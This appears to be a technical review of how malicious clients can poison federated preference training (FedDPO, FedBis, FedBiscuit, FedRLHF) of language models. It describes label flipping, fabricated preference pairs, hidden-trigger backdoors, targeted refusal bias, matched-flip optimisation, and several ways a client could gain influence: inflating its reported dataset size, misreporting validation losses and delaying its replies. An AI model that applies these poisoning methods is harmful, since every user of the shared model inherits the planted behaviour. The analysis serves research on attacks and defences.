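# Poisoning of federated preference alignment and federated RLHF by malicious clients

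## What is federated learning from preferences, and who could poison it?

Federated preference alignment trains a shared language model on human judgments without gathering those judgments in one place. Each client (a user's phone, a hospital, a company) keeps a private set of comparisons between answers, trains a copy of the model on them and sends the result to a server. The server combines the results and returns one shared model to every client. A malicious client can poison the shared model for everyone by training on preferences it has reversed or invented, or by tampering with what it uploads.

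### Learning from comparisons

The training data consists of preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two answers, one marked by somebody as better. *OpenFedLLM* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a software framework for federated training of language models, gives an example in which the prompt asks how to make a bomb. The preferred answer apologizes and declines, and the other begins "Sure, here are three key steps." A model that trains on many such pairs learns to refuse. A label flip moves the mark to the other answer without changing the text, so that the same pair trains the model to comply.

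Training needs some link between a comparison and a number. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

How often a labeler picks answer A depends only on the difference between the two rewards, called the reward margin. At a margin of zero, they pick each answer half the time. They pick A about 88% of the time at a margin of 2 and about 98% at a margin of 4. Under this model, some votes go to the worse answer, so an occasional flipped label is not unusual.

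A reward model is a network that scores answers, often the language model itself with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Write y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one. Training then minimizes

L_R = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))],

which falls as the margin in favor of the marked answer grows. Nothing in the formula depends on who placed the mark, or why.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the finished reward model to adjust the language model, or policy, π_θ. In the standard form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, review, the policy maximizes

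E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy can drift to answers unlike any that the reward model trained on, where the reward model's scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

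Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can skip the separate reward model. The policy that maximizes the objective above has a known form, π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers and far too large to compute. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels, and what remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

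L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))].

This is the same as the reward model loss, with a ratio of probabilities replacing the reward. Ye and colleagues preferred DPO for federated training because two-stage RLHF is tedious to run across many clients, and if training becomes unstable, a restart involves all of them. Under DPO, a bad preference acts directly on the language model, so the choice also matters for poisoning.

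### Training where the preferences are

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning to train models on phone data without making people upload their photos or typed text, which can include passwords. Its rule for combining the phones' updates, federated averaging (FedAvg), is still standard. When applied to preferences, one round works as follows.

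1. The server picks some of the clients, typically at random, and sends them the current shared model θ.
2. Each chosen client i takes a number of gradient steps on its own n_i preference pairs, with the DPO loss or the reward model loss, and arrives at its own version θ_i.
3. The client uploads θ_i, or the difference between θ_i and θ. The pairs stay where they are.
4. The server computes the weighted mean Σ w_i θ_i, with w_i = n_i/Σ_j n_j, and the next round starts from that.

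Three clients with 100, 300 and 600 pairs thus get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If every client took part and made just one step on all its data, the weighted mean would equal one step of pooled training, meaning ordinary training on one central dataset. Clients make many steps instead to reduce the number of communication rounds, which fell by a factor of 10 to 100 in experiments by McMahan and colleagues.

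An attacker can also exploit the weights, because a client with more pairs counts for more and the server cannot count pairs it never sees. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) tested poisoning on federated classifiers and found that capping each client's dataset size was a highly effective defense against poisoned data. It did not test preference tasks.

Clients usually train and send a low-rank adapter (LoRA) because it is much smaller than the full weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method, which freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and trains only a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the adapter takes up about 670 megabytes and the full weights about 28 gigabytes, according to *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential* (Jiang, Liu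 and Sarkar, 2026).

### Why keep preferences local, and what it costs

Privacy is the main reason to federate preference learning. A preference record contains both what a user asked and what they liked, and Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, expect most people to refuse to share it. They also read the European GDPR and California's CCPA as forbidding training on private data without explicit consent. Jiang and colleagues add that a clinician's rating of a diagnostic answer may carry protected health information, and a lawyer's rating may reveal privileged deliberation. They grant that pooling such data can still be lawful, depending on consent, de-identification and jurisdiction.

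They also argue that central annotation draws on people who are easy to recruit and pay, so the resulting datasets overrepresent English-speaking, Western and high-income views. If training could happen locally, a rural hospital in Kenya or a legal clinic in Bangladesh could contribute without giving up its records. They are proposing a research program more than reporting results. Their experiment used a model of about 16 million parameters, 120 preference pairs and five simulated clients.

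In federated learning, the server cannot read the labels. A developer with pooled data can run a safety filter over all of it before training starts, but in the federated setting, as Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *FedDetox*, the server receives only model updates. Nobody at the server can open the bomb question and see that the wrong answer is marked. McMahan and colleagues observed that averaging does not require knowing which client sent which update, so updates can also be sent anonymously. This protects users' privacy but makes it harder to trace a bad update to the client that sent it.

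Jiang and colleagues argue instead that a central preference dataset is a single target, whereas a hostile client in federated learning can corrupt only its own contribution. This is true of the data but less true of the model, because every client's contribution enters the same average. They also concede that central training is easier to audit.

### What an attacker might want

Clients can introduce harmful preferences without malicious intent. Zhu and colleagues study what they call "unintended poisoning," in which clients train on chat logs or web text without realizing that some of it is toxic. They study federated DPO itself, which makes the work unusually relevant, but none of their clients tries to avoid detection.

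A deliberate attacker, perhaps a competitor, may only want to make the model worse. Shejwalkar and colleagues take this general degradation seriously because it can last, since a provider whose model loses a few points of accuracy has no unpoisoned version to compare it with. Other attackers would want the model to stop refusing harmful requests, which is the damage Zhu and colleagues worry about.

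A narrower aim is to bias the model on a single topic. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) trained models to refuse ordinary questions about a chosen group, such as men, lawyers or the Democratic Party. When the target was men, they also included the same questions about women or non-binary people, with helpful answers, so that the model would link the refusal to the group rather than the question. A filter that scans outputs for harmful text does not flag a polite refusal. Their federated evidence comes from instruction tuning, where clients train on example answers rather than comparisons between answers.

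The attacker can also hide the behavior behind a trigger, a word or phrase that sets it off while the model otherwise acts normally. PoisonBench, a benchmark for poisoned preference learning, includes such attacks. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), they make a model less helpful or more toxic only when the trigger is present, while another group of attacks inserts mentions of a brand or political figure into its answers.

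### What an attacker can do

The most limited attacker can only flip preference labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies this case for pooled data and notes that the attack is difficult because a flip is all or nothing and its effect on the final policy is indirect and hard to predict. Flips can still steer a model, and the RankPoison attack used them to make one write noticeably longer answers.

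An ordinary user of a chat product can do somewhat more, because the user also picks the prompt. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the model writes every answer and the user can only vote. The user asks the model to flip a coin and give a true statement on heads and a false one on tails, then upvotes the false one. In models with 7 billion parameters, such votes planted facts about an invented animal, fake financial news and insecure coding habits. These experiments pooled the feedback, but the federated design of Wu and colleagues gives each client nearly the same powers, since the client asks the questions and chooses between two answers the model writes.

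A client that can edit its own dataset can fabricate preferences, inventing the prompt and both answers. A client that controls its own training software can also change the training. In the attack by Al Mamun and colleagues, the malicious client multiplies the loss on its target examples by a factor above 1 and chooses its own learning rate and number of passes. A client with this control could also skip training and upload any numbers it likes. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this advantage with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to x is 0 or 1 whatever the data. The client can report a gradient of 50, which no poisoned example could produce.

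Finally, an attacker can run many clients, either by taking over real devices or by registering fake accounts. The share of clients it controls is the malicious fraction, δ, and realistic values depend on who the clients are. Much of the earlier attack literature assumed 20% to 50%. Shejwalkar and colleagues object that 25% of a keyboard app's billion installations would mean 250 million phones. They consider 0.1% a practical ceiling for attackers who only corrupt data and 0.01% for those who must break into the device to alter updates. They based these figures on surveys and conversations with practitioners. When the clients are organizations, such as ten hospitals, compromising one gives δ = 0.1, although Shejwalkar and colleagues expect contracts and professional maintenance to make such a compromise unlikely.

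Attackers also differ in what they know. A phone user who only supplies bad data typically cannot see the parameters or outputs of the model being trained, which on a phone is separate from the model that answers questions. An attacker who controls the device or the company's training server receives the shared model each time the central server picks that client, and can adapt the attack from round to round. Access to honest clients' data is a much stronger assumption, which Shejwalkar and colleagues dismiss as impractical.

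### Honest training on bad labels

Guarantees for federated learning depend heavily on whether a malicious client still follows the training procedure. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines label poisoning as an attack in which any fraction of a client's labels may be wrong, but the client computes its update exactly as prescribed. A Byzantine client, by contrast, may send the server anything. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider notion of data poisoning, in which the client trains honestly but its whole dataset may be corrupt. Fabricated preferences fit this wider notion and go beyond label poisoning, because the prompts and answers are false as well as the preference labels.

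Peng and colleagues quantify the difference by bounding how far a client's gradient can lie from the average gradient of the honest clients. An honest client's gradient lies within a distance ξ, which measures heterogeneity, the extent to which honest clients differ because their data or tastes differ. A label-poisoned client's gradient lies within a distance A. They prove that A is finite for softmax regression, a simple classifier, and find the same in experiments with neural networks, but they did not examine preference losses. If A is finite and all clients have equal weight, a malicious fraction δ of the clients can shift a plain average by at most δA in one step, so a tenth of the clients can shift it by at most a tenth of A. Byzantine clients have no such bound, and a single one can shift a plain average by any amount. A company that runs its own training server can do this, but someone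 pressing buttons in an unmodified app cannot.

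## What do clients send to the server, and where can a malicious client interfere?

Designs for federated preference alignment differ mainly in what the clients train. In FedDPO, they train the language model itself. In FedBis and FedBiscuit, they train a separate model that picks the better of two answers. In FedRLHF, they use reinforcement learning to improve a policy against their own rewards. The preferences stay with the clients in every case, but where a malicious client can interfere depends on the design. These points of interference can be identified from the algorithms. The damage an attacker could do through them is unknown from the papers that introduced these designs, because they tested only honest clients, on federated preference datasets or simulated feedback.

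### FedDPO: clients train the language model

Ye and colleagues introduced FedDPO, which uses federated averaging with the DPO loss on each client. Training starts from a model that already follows instructions, and every client uses a frozen copy of that model as the reference policy throughout training. Clients upload only their LoRA adapters, which have about 4.2 million parameters for a model with 6.7 billion, or 0.06%.

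Their safety experiment split 161,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of judgments about helpful and harmless answers, among five clients. The server drew two of them in each of 100 rounds. The starting model was deliberately "uncensored" and refused only 15.6% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench test set. FedDPO with plain averaging raised that to 39.0%, compared with 31.4% when one client trained alone. Other averaging methods gave rates from 19.2% to 44.8%, so even without an attack, the choice of method changed the refusal rate by up to about 26 percentage points. An attacker in this setting could succeed by keeping the model from learning to refuse, without having to remove refusals from a safe model.

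With so few clients, each one has a large influence. If the server draws two of five clients each round, a single malicious client takes part in 40% of rounds and supplies half of the average in those rounds when the datasets are equal in size. Because the server weights clients by dataset size, the malicious client can raise its share to 90% by claiming nine times as many preference pairs as the other client.

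DPO updates the language model directly, so a client that fabricates preferences can train the model toward a brand name or false claim that it would rarely produce unprompted. Even someone who could read the fabricated data may not notice anything odd. Ye and colleagues observe that a detailed, correct answer about making a bomb resembles a detailed, correct answer about building a house. They list malicious clients as an open problem and doubt that existing defenses would work in this setting, because researchers had mostly tested them on image classifiers in which all parameters were trained.

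Averaging adapters adds a complication, because the server averages the two matrices of each adapter, B and A, separately. With two equally weighted clients, the shared correction is

½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂).

Neither client trained the products B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which combine one client's matrix with the other's. Limiting how far a malicious client can shift the average of the uploaded numbers therefore does not by itself limit how far it can shift the model's weights.

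The nearest comparison between attackers who alter only their data and those who also alter their uploads comes from federated instruction tuning, not preference training. With 10% malicious clients, Al Mamun and colleagues measured refusals on the targeted topic at 58.75% when the attackers only supplied bad data and at 66.25% when they also manipulated their updates. Bad data alone caused most of the damage, which suggests that preventing attackers from tampering with the training software would not be enough, although DPO may respond differently.

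In a variant of this design, Spadea and Seneviratne (2025, *Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*) replaced DPO with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers rated good or bad instead of from pairs. They split each preference pair into two examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter model under seven averaging methods. KTO beat DPO on all three of their benchmarks under every method, sometimes narrowly. When they distributed the examples at random, so that the good and bad answers to one prompt could go to different clients, KTO still beat DPO in 20 of the 21 comparisons.

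KTO suits chat products, which often collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. It also simplifies an attack, because a harmful answer with a thumbs-up is a complete training example and the attacker doesn't need a second answer to compare it with.

### Convergence to a poisoned objective

Jiang (2026), in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, gives the first proof that FedDPO converges. Suppose that all N clients take part in each of R rounds and make E local steps of size η. The average squared gradient over the run is then at most

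2(F₀ − F*)/(ηER) + 2Lηζ²/N + 8L²η²Eκ².

A gradient near zero means training has settled. F₀ − F* is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, L measures how quickly gradients change as the model changes, and ζ² is the noise from training on random batches. κ² is the mean squared distance between a client's gradient and the average gradient. It resembles the heterogeneity ξ, but it averages this distance over clients instead of limiting it for each one. More local steps reduce communication but let clients with different preferences drift further apart between rounds, which is why E multiplies κ². With more rounds and a suitably smaller step size, the whole bound goes to zero.

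This guarantee offers no protection against poisoning, because the loss F is the weighted sum of all clients' losses, including those of malicious clients. If clients with reversed labels hold a tenth of the weight, then by the theorem FedDPO converges to a stationary point of a loss in which a tenth of the weight rewards the wrong answers, and training can look normal throughout. Jiang lists Byzantine clients among the practical problems that the analysis leaves out.

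One step of the derivation does bear on attackers who can only change data. The gradient from a single pair has the size

β · σ(−m) · ‖∇log π(preferred) − ∇log π(rejected)‖,

where m is the reward margin. Since σ never exceeds 1, the gradient cannot exceed β times the difference between the two answers' gradients, and swapping the label leaves that difference the same size. A client that trains as prescribed on flipped labels thus cannot produce an arbitrarily large gradient, at least for the simple log-linear policies that the proof covers. Peng and colleagues had established the corresponding fact for softmax regression. The bound on the squared gradient grows in proportion to the length of the answers, though, so a client that invents its own text might gain influence by making it long.

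Jiang also states a lower bound under which heterogeneity can leave an error of order Eκ²/S when the server samples S clients per round. This is hard to reconcile with the upper bound, where the κ² term vanishes as the step size shrinks. It is safer to conclude that heterogeneity slows training than that it permanently limits how far the error can fall.

The experiments are small, with five clients and a model of 82 million parameters. The measured gradient ended at about 0.56 when one client took part per round, 0.29 with three and 0.10 with all five. Delays also hurt training. In a version that lets clients start from an outdated shared model, the gradient reached about 0.30 without delay but stayed near 0.70 when models could be up to two rounds old. A malicious client could exploit this by answering late, which would look like a phone with a poor connection.

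### Reference drift

DPO scores every answer against the reference policy, so clients need to use the same one. Jiang and colleagues gave the name reference drift to what happens when they do not. If clients i and j hold the same policy but different references, the rewards they implicitly assign to an answer y differ by

β log(π_ref,j(y|x) / π_ref,i(y|x)).

The policy cancels out, so two clients with identical models and preferences can still compute different margins, because each compares its model with its own reference. The references could differ if clients replaced them at different times. In the original FedDPO, this difference does not arise between honest clients because they all keep the same frozen reference.

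Jiang and colleagues propose a synchronized reference update, in which the server periodically sends every client the current shared policy to use as its new reference. In their test with a 16-million-parameter model, the loss stayed at about 0.68 to 0.70 without reference updates and fell to about 0.62 with them. A model identical to its reference has a loss of log 2, or 0.693, so the model trained without reference updates had learned almost nothing.

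Reference drift is a doubtful explanation for the stall. A peer-to-peer version in which every client kept its initial reference reached 0.55, the best result apart from pooled training, so frozen references cannot alone explain it. The worked example doesn't isolate reference drift either. In it, two clients' gradients cancel and training stops, but the clients have opposite preferences as well as different references, and opposite preferences would be enough to make the gradients cancel.

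Resets could also make poisoning harder to undo. With a fixed reference, every honest client's loss penalizes departure from the original clean model, but after a reset it penalizes departure from the current shared policy, including whatever a malicious client has already put into it. Jiang and colleagues did not test malicious clients, so how much this matters is unknown. With or without resets, a client that controls its own training software can use any reference it likes, and the server receives only the resulting adapter.

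Personalized designs relax the requirement that all clients share one policy. For example, *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026) averages the base model and leaves the adapters on the clients.

### FedBis: clients train a judge

Wu and colleagues do not give clients access to the language model's weights. Clients instead train a binary selector, which reads a prompt with two answers and outputs "A" or "B". The server uses the selector in place of the clients' own judgment. The basic version is called FedBis.

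1. Each client builds its dataset by choosing between pairs of answers that a model on its device writes to its questions. The dataset stays fixed during training.
2. Some of the clients train the shared selector on their pairs and upload its adapter. They show it every pair in both orders, so that it cannot learn to favor whichever answer comes first.
3. The server averages the adapters, and the process repeats for 500 rounds.
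4. The server has the language model write several answers to each of its own prompts. The selector picks the winner of each pair of answers.
5. The server runs ordinary DPO on these pairs.

A malicious client can still flip labels, invent pairs and upload altered weights, but these attacks affect the language model only through the selector's choices. The text of a fabricated preference never enters DPO training, because the language model trains on its own answers. To plant a brand name, the attacker would need the model to mention it in some answers and the selector to choose those answers. A hidden trigger would probably also have to appear in the server's prompts. Hillel and colleagues got around a similar limit by writing prompts that led the model to produce the false statement they wanted, but in FedBis the server picks the prompts for the DPO stage.

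Malicious clients can still target qualities that already vary between answers, such as length, tone or readiness to refuse. Even a slight bias in the selector toward the wrong answers would apply to every prompt the server labels, and the summarization experiment had 42,782 of them.

In that experiment, the largest client held 12,985 of the 92,858 pairs, or 14%, and the smallest held one. FedBis multiplies each upload by the client's overall weight and by M/A, where M is the number of clients and A is the number that the server samples. With 53 clients, five of them sampled, and weights that follow dataset size, the largest client's adapter gets a factor of 0.14 × 53/5, or about 1.5. In an ordinary weighted mean, the weights of all clients add up to only 1. The FedBis rule is correct on average over many rounds, but a client that overstates its dataset size gains especially large influence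 in the rounds where it takes part.

Wu and colleagues suggest using secure aggregation to stop the server from inferring a user's preferences from that user's selector. Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic methods that let the server see only the combined upload, so it would also hide a malicious selector among the honest ones.

### FedBiscuit: several judges and a vote

Even without attackers, a single selector has to fit clients with conflicting preferences, and the language model may learn to write answers that the selector picks but that are no better (reward hacking). FedBiscuit addresses both problems by training an odd number of selectors, usually three, with different groups of clients.

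Training begins with a warm-up of 50 rounds per selector. All selectors start as copies of the same pretrained model, but they become slightly different because a different random sequence of clients trains each one. The server then regroups the clients every 50 rounds for summarization and every 100 for question answering. To do this, it sends all the selectors to every client, and each client reports its average loss for each selector on a few pairs it has held back from training. The server assigns each client to the selector with the lowest reported loss.

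This rule alone could put most clients in one group, so the server caps the fullest group and moves the surplus clients to selectors that fit them less well, until group sizes differ by at most one. Fifty-three clients end up in groups of 18, 18 and 17. Each group then trains its own selector, and the server labels its pairs for DPO by majority vote among the selectors.

The reported losses give a malicious client a way to interfere that does not exist in FedBis. The server cannot check these losses because it has no access to the held-back pairs. A client can report a low loss for the selector it wants to train and high losses for the others. If lower losses take priority when a group is full, a client that reports a loss of zero gets the place and pushes an honest client into a less suitable group. Attackers who coordinate their reports could try to control two of three selectors and therefore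 the vote.

Each selector also learns from very few clients at a time. For summarization, the server samples five clients per round across all three groups, so each selector gets fewer than two on average. A malicious client will often be the only one updating its selector in a round, which leaves the server no other upload for that selector to compare with the malicious one.

FedBiscuit dampens individual updates. If only client i trains a selector in a round, the new selector is (1 − p_i) times the old one plus p_i times the client's version, where p_i is the client's overall weight. With equal weights, one of 53 clients moves its selector less than 2% of the way toward its own version. This slows honest and malicious clients equally, and a Byzantine client can get around it by uploading a selector 50 times further from the old one.

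### How well the selectors work without attackers

Wu and colleagues built two tests from real human preferences. For summarization, each of 53 clients held one paid annotator's comparisons of Reddit summaries. For question answering, they divided 260,814 comparisons of Reddit answers among 200 clients, concentrating each client's share on certain topics. The summarization figures below give the percentage of 6,553 posts for which an automated judge preferred the model's summary to a human-written one. The question-answering figures are win rates against GPT-4 on 805 instructions, adjusted for answer length. The figures for FedBis and FedBiscuit are each method's best result across several selectors or sets of prompts.

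| | Summaries, Gemma-2B | Summaries, LLaMA-2-7B | Answers, Gemma-2B | Answers, LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 67.27 | 76.79 | 2.40 | 4.80 |
| FedDPO | 49.03 | 77.02 | 3.28 | 4.98 |
| FedBis | 86.69 | 91.87 | 4.58 | 5.25 |
| FedBiscuit | 83.81 | 91.32 | 4.14 | 5.63 |

FedDPO made Gemma-2B's summaries 18 points worse, even with no malicious clients. Wu and colleagues suspect that the summaries in the annotators' pairs were too different from the model's own, whereas the selector designs run DPO on text the model has just produced. That difference cannot be the whole explanation, because LLaMA-2-7B trained on the same pairs and did not get worse. On question answering, FedDPO improved both models slightly.

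FedBis did better than FedBiscuit on summaries. The annotators had met regularly to agree on standards, so there was little disagreement for separate groups to capture. On question answering with LLaMA-2-7B, FedBiscuit scored only 0.38 points higher than FedBis, with a reported uncertainty of about 0.3 on each score.

The quality of Gemma-2B's summaries ranged from 74% to 87% depending only on which model served as the selector and how many selectors there were. A server operator therefore could not infer a poisoning attack from a ten-point drop in quality.

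None of the 53 or 200 clients was malicious. Wu and colleagues use "adversarial dynamic" to mean the language model exploiting flaws in the selector. Having three selectors may help against that, since at least two of them have to favor an answer, but clients corrupting the selectors themselves is a different problem.

### FedRLHF: clients keep their own rewards

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FedRLHF*, moved the reinforcement learning onto the clients. Client k defines its own reward

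R_k = R_k⁰ + λH_k,

where R_k⁰ is a built-in reward for the task, H_k is the feedback of the client's user, and λ sets how much the feedback counts. In each round the client produces outputs with the current policy, collects feedback on them, takes several steps toward higher reward and uploads the change in the policy's parameters. The server adds the plain mean of these changes to the shared policy. The feedback, the reward function and any local reward model stay with the client.

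In FedRLHF, feedback arrives during training, so a malicious user can adapt it to the model's current behavior, whereas a FedBis client fixes its dataset before training starts. An attacker who controls the client software has even more freedom, because FedRLHF doesn't require comparisons. The attacker can write a reward function that rewards every mention of a product and use reinforcement learning to find the wording. The server has no basis for calling that reward wrong, because FedRLHF relies on differing rewards for personalization.

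The convergence proof assumes that feedback never exceeds a maximum size H_max. Under this and several other assumptions, the final policy falls short of the best one by at most

(L/(μT))(J* − J₀) + (G² + σ²)/(2μK) + (L/μ)λH_max,

where T is the number of rounds, K the number of clients, J* − J₀ the initial shortfall, G and σ² limits on the size and noise of the gradients, and L and μ constants describing the shape of the objective. The λH_max term does not shrink with more rounds or more clients. It might look like a cap on what poisoned feedback can do. But the shortfall is measured against the best policy for the average reward, and a malicious client's reward is part of that average. The cap on feedback also binds only clients whose software enforces it.

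The experiments were small, and no one gave feedback directly during training. In a film recommendation task with ten clients, a simulator derived feedback between −1 and 1 from real users' ratings, and accuracy rose from 62.9% to 77.7% in five rounds. The server weighted clients in this task by their number of examples, so a malicious client could gain influence by overstating that number, which a plain mean would prevent.

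In the language task, five clients trained GPT-2 to write film reviews, with a sentiment classifier standing in for the user. The clients gave sentiment between 0.1 and 0.9 of the total reward weight, but the average reward still rose from about 0.52 to 0.68 in a single run. Honest clients can apparently pursue quite different mixes of goals without stopping progress. Fan and colleagues mention that the server could use a median-based rule instead of the mean, but leave robust aggregation to future work and tested no attackers.

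### Entry points compared

The table shows what each design exposes if clients follow it as published. An ordinary user can typically alter only the labels, and altering anything in the last three columns requires control over the client's software. Designs in which groups of users send only reward scores expose a different set of inputs.

| Design | Labels | Invented pairs | Uploaded weights | Reported dataset size | Reported validation loss |
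|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedDPO | Train the language model directly | Attacker's text enters the language model's training | Language model adapter | Sets the client's weight | Not used |
| FedBis | Train the shared selector | Affect the selector only | Selector adapter | Matters if weights follow size | Not used |
| FedBiscuit | Train one of several selectors | Affect one selector at a time | Adapter of the assigned selector | Matters if weights follow size | Decides which selector the client trains |
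| FedRLHF | Feedback shapes the local reward | Not needed, since the client can invent the reward itself | Change in the policy | Ignored under the plain mean, used in the film test | Not used |

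## How does a flipped or fabricated preference change the shared reward or policy?

A label flip removes a vote for the better answer and adds one for the worse. How far this moves the shared model depends on which comparisons the attacker flips, how many honest clients hold data on the same subject, and how long clients train before the server averages their updates. The mathematics of flips comes from research on pooled preference data, and the results on local training come from general federated learning theory, which mostly assumes honest clients. The examples below, with ten or a hundred clients, combine the two under simple assumptions and are illustrations, not measurements.

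### What a flip adds to the gradient

Suppose the reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ·ψ(x, y). Here ψ turns a prompt and an answer into a fixed list of numbers, called features, and θ holds the weights that training adjusts. For a pair with preferred answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, write z = ψ(x, y_w) − ψ(x, y_l). The reward margin is then θ·z, the loss is −log σ(θ·z), and the gradient is

- −(1 − σ(θ·z)) z with the true label,
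- σ(θ·z) z with the flipped label.

Flipping a preference adds exactly z to the gradient whatever the current model is, so an attacker who knows the features can compute this change before training starts.

The gradients from the true and flipped labels change during training. At a margin of 0, they have equal strength, 0.5 each, in opposite directions. At a margin of 4, the true label's gradient has strength 0.018 and the flipped label's has 0.982, so it takes about 55 honest copies of the pair to balance one flipped copy. Once the model has learned the honest pairs, their gradients are small and those of the flipped pairs are at their largest.

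Yang, Xu and Lai prove the matching result for DPO in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. If the policy is log-linear, where π(y|x) is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)), a flip adds βz to the loss gradient. For a neural network, the shift is β times the difference between the gradients of log π for the two answers. This shift is exact too, but it changes as the model changes, so an attacker cannot compute it once and reuse it throughout training. In two-stage RLHF, the constant shift applies only to a linear reward model, and its effect on the policy also depends on the reinforcement learning that follows.

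In a federated round with a single local step, a flip by client i shifts the averaged gradient by w_i z/n_i, where w_i is the client's weight and n_i is its number of pairs. If weights are proportional to dataset size, a flip counts the same whichever client holds the pair. If the server weights all clients equally, one flip by a client with 10 pairs counts as much as ten flips by a client with 100.

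### Choosing which labels to flip

Because each flip adds a known vector, an attacker with a particular policy in mind can treat the choice of flips as a matching problem. Let θ† be the parameters of the target policy. Clean training would not stop there, because the clean loss has some nonzero gradient g† at that point. The attacker needs flips that cancel it:

Vx = −g†.

Each column of V is the fixed shift from flipping one pair, and each entry of x is 1 if that pair is flipped and 0 otherwise. The attacker looks for the smallest set of flips whose shifts add up to −g†. If the sum matches exactly, training on the poisoned data ends at θ†, because the analysis adds a quadratic penalty that gives the loss a single minimum. If the sum is slightly off, training ends near θ†.

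Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, so Yang, Xu and Lai offer two approximate methods. One is based on lattice reduction, a technique for finding short combinations of vectors, and is practical only for small datasets. The other is a greedy method that repeatedly picks the pair whose vector lines up best with what remains to be cancelled, then subtracts that vector.

The lattice and greedy algorithms were both tested on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which contains comparisons of Reddit answers. Of 50 pairs, 7 were chosen at random, and the algorithms received the vector that flipping those 7 would produce, but not the list of pairs. Both recovered all 7 flips, the lattice method in 0.69 seconds and the greedy one in about 0.14 milliseconds. After retraining, the poisoned policy was at a distance of 0.224 from the clean one. Across the SHP runs, the distance from the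 target policy was about 0.012.

This confirms that the geometry works, but the test favored the attacker because a solution was guaranteed to exist, the attacker knew the features, and the model scored fixed pairs instead of writing text. The 0.012 distance is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the distance changed little even at settings where the lattice method missed most of the planted flips.

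*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), a follow-up, runs a harder test in which the target is the mirror image of the clean policy and a solution is not guaranteed. On samples of 6,000 pairs from three preference datasets, flipping 5% of labels left 67% to 70% of the target gradient uncancelled, and flipping 30% left 10% to 17%.

They also compared ways of choosing which labels to flip, keeping the number of flips the same. With 30% of 160,000 SHP labels flipped, the KL divergence from the clean policy was 0.041 for random flips, 0.155 for the flips with the longest arrows and 0.289 for flips chosen by matching. Only 42% of the matched flips were among the 30% of pairs with the longest arrows, so direction matters as well as length. More than a fifth of the pairs had no feature difference, and flipping those has no effect. Chosen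 flips can be potent in neural reward models too. In the most extreme case in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the attack needed to flip only 0.3% of the labels.

A malicious client is weaker than the attacker in these tests because it can flip only its own pairs and has to guess g†, which depends on every client's data.

### When too few flips are available

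We can also use the same geometry to prove that an attack is impossible. Yang, Xu and Lai limit every feature vector to length 1, so each flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, and an exact attack needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips. They note that a smaller β makes each flip weaker. But lowering β is a weak defense, because most of g† comes from preference pairs whose gradients also shrink with β.

Two certificates give sharper limits. No set of K flips can bring the remaining gradient at θ† down to ε or less if either of these holds:

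- ‖g†‖ − ε > √K · ‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the largest factor by which V can stretch a vector,
- (‖g†‖ − ε)² > B²(K + μK(K − 1)), where B is the length of the longest arrow and μ is the greatest similarity in direction between any two arrows, from 0 to 1.

Ten flips with arrows of length 1 could cancel a gradient of length 10 if all the arrows pointed the same way. In a random subset of SHP, μ was 0.807, which lowers that limit to about 9.1. In a subset selected for dissimilar pairs, μ was 0.263 and the limit is about 5.8. More varied data therefore make it easier to rule out an attack.

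Passing either test rules out reaching a particular target by flipping preferences, but the attacker may have another target or settle for general damage. Failing both tests does not show that an attack exists. A federated server could not run the calculation because it requires the features of preference pairs that never leave the clients.

### What fabrication adds

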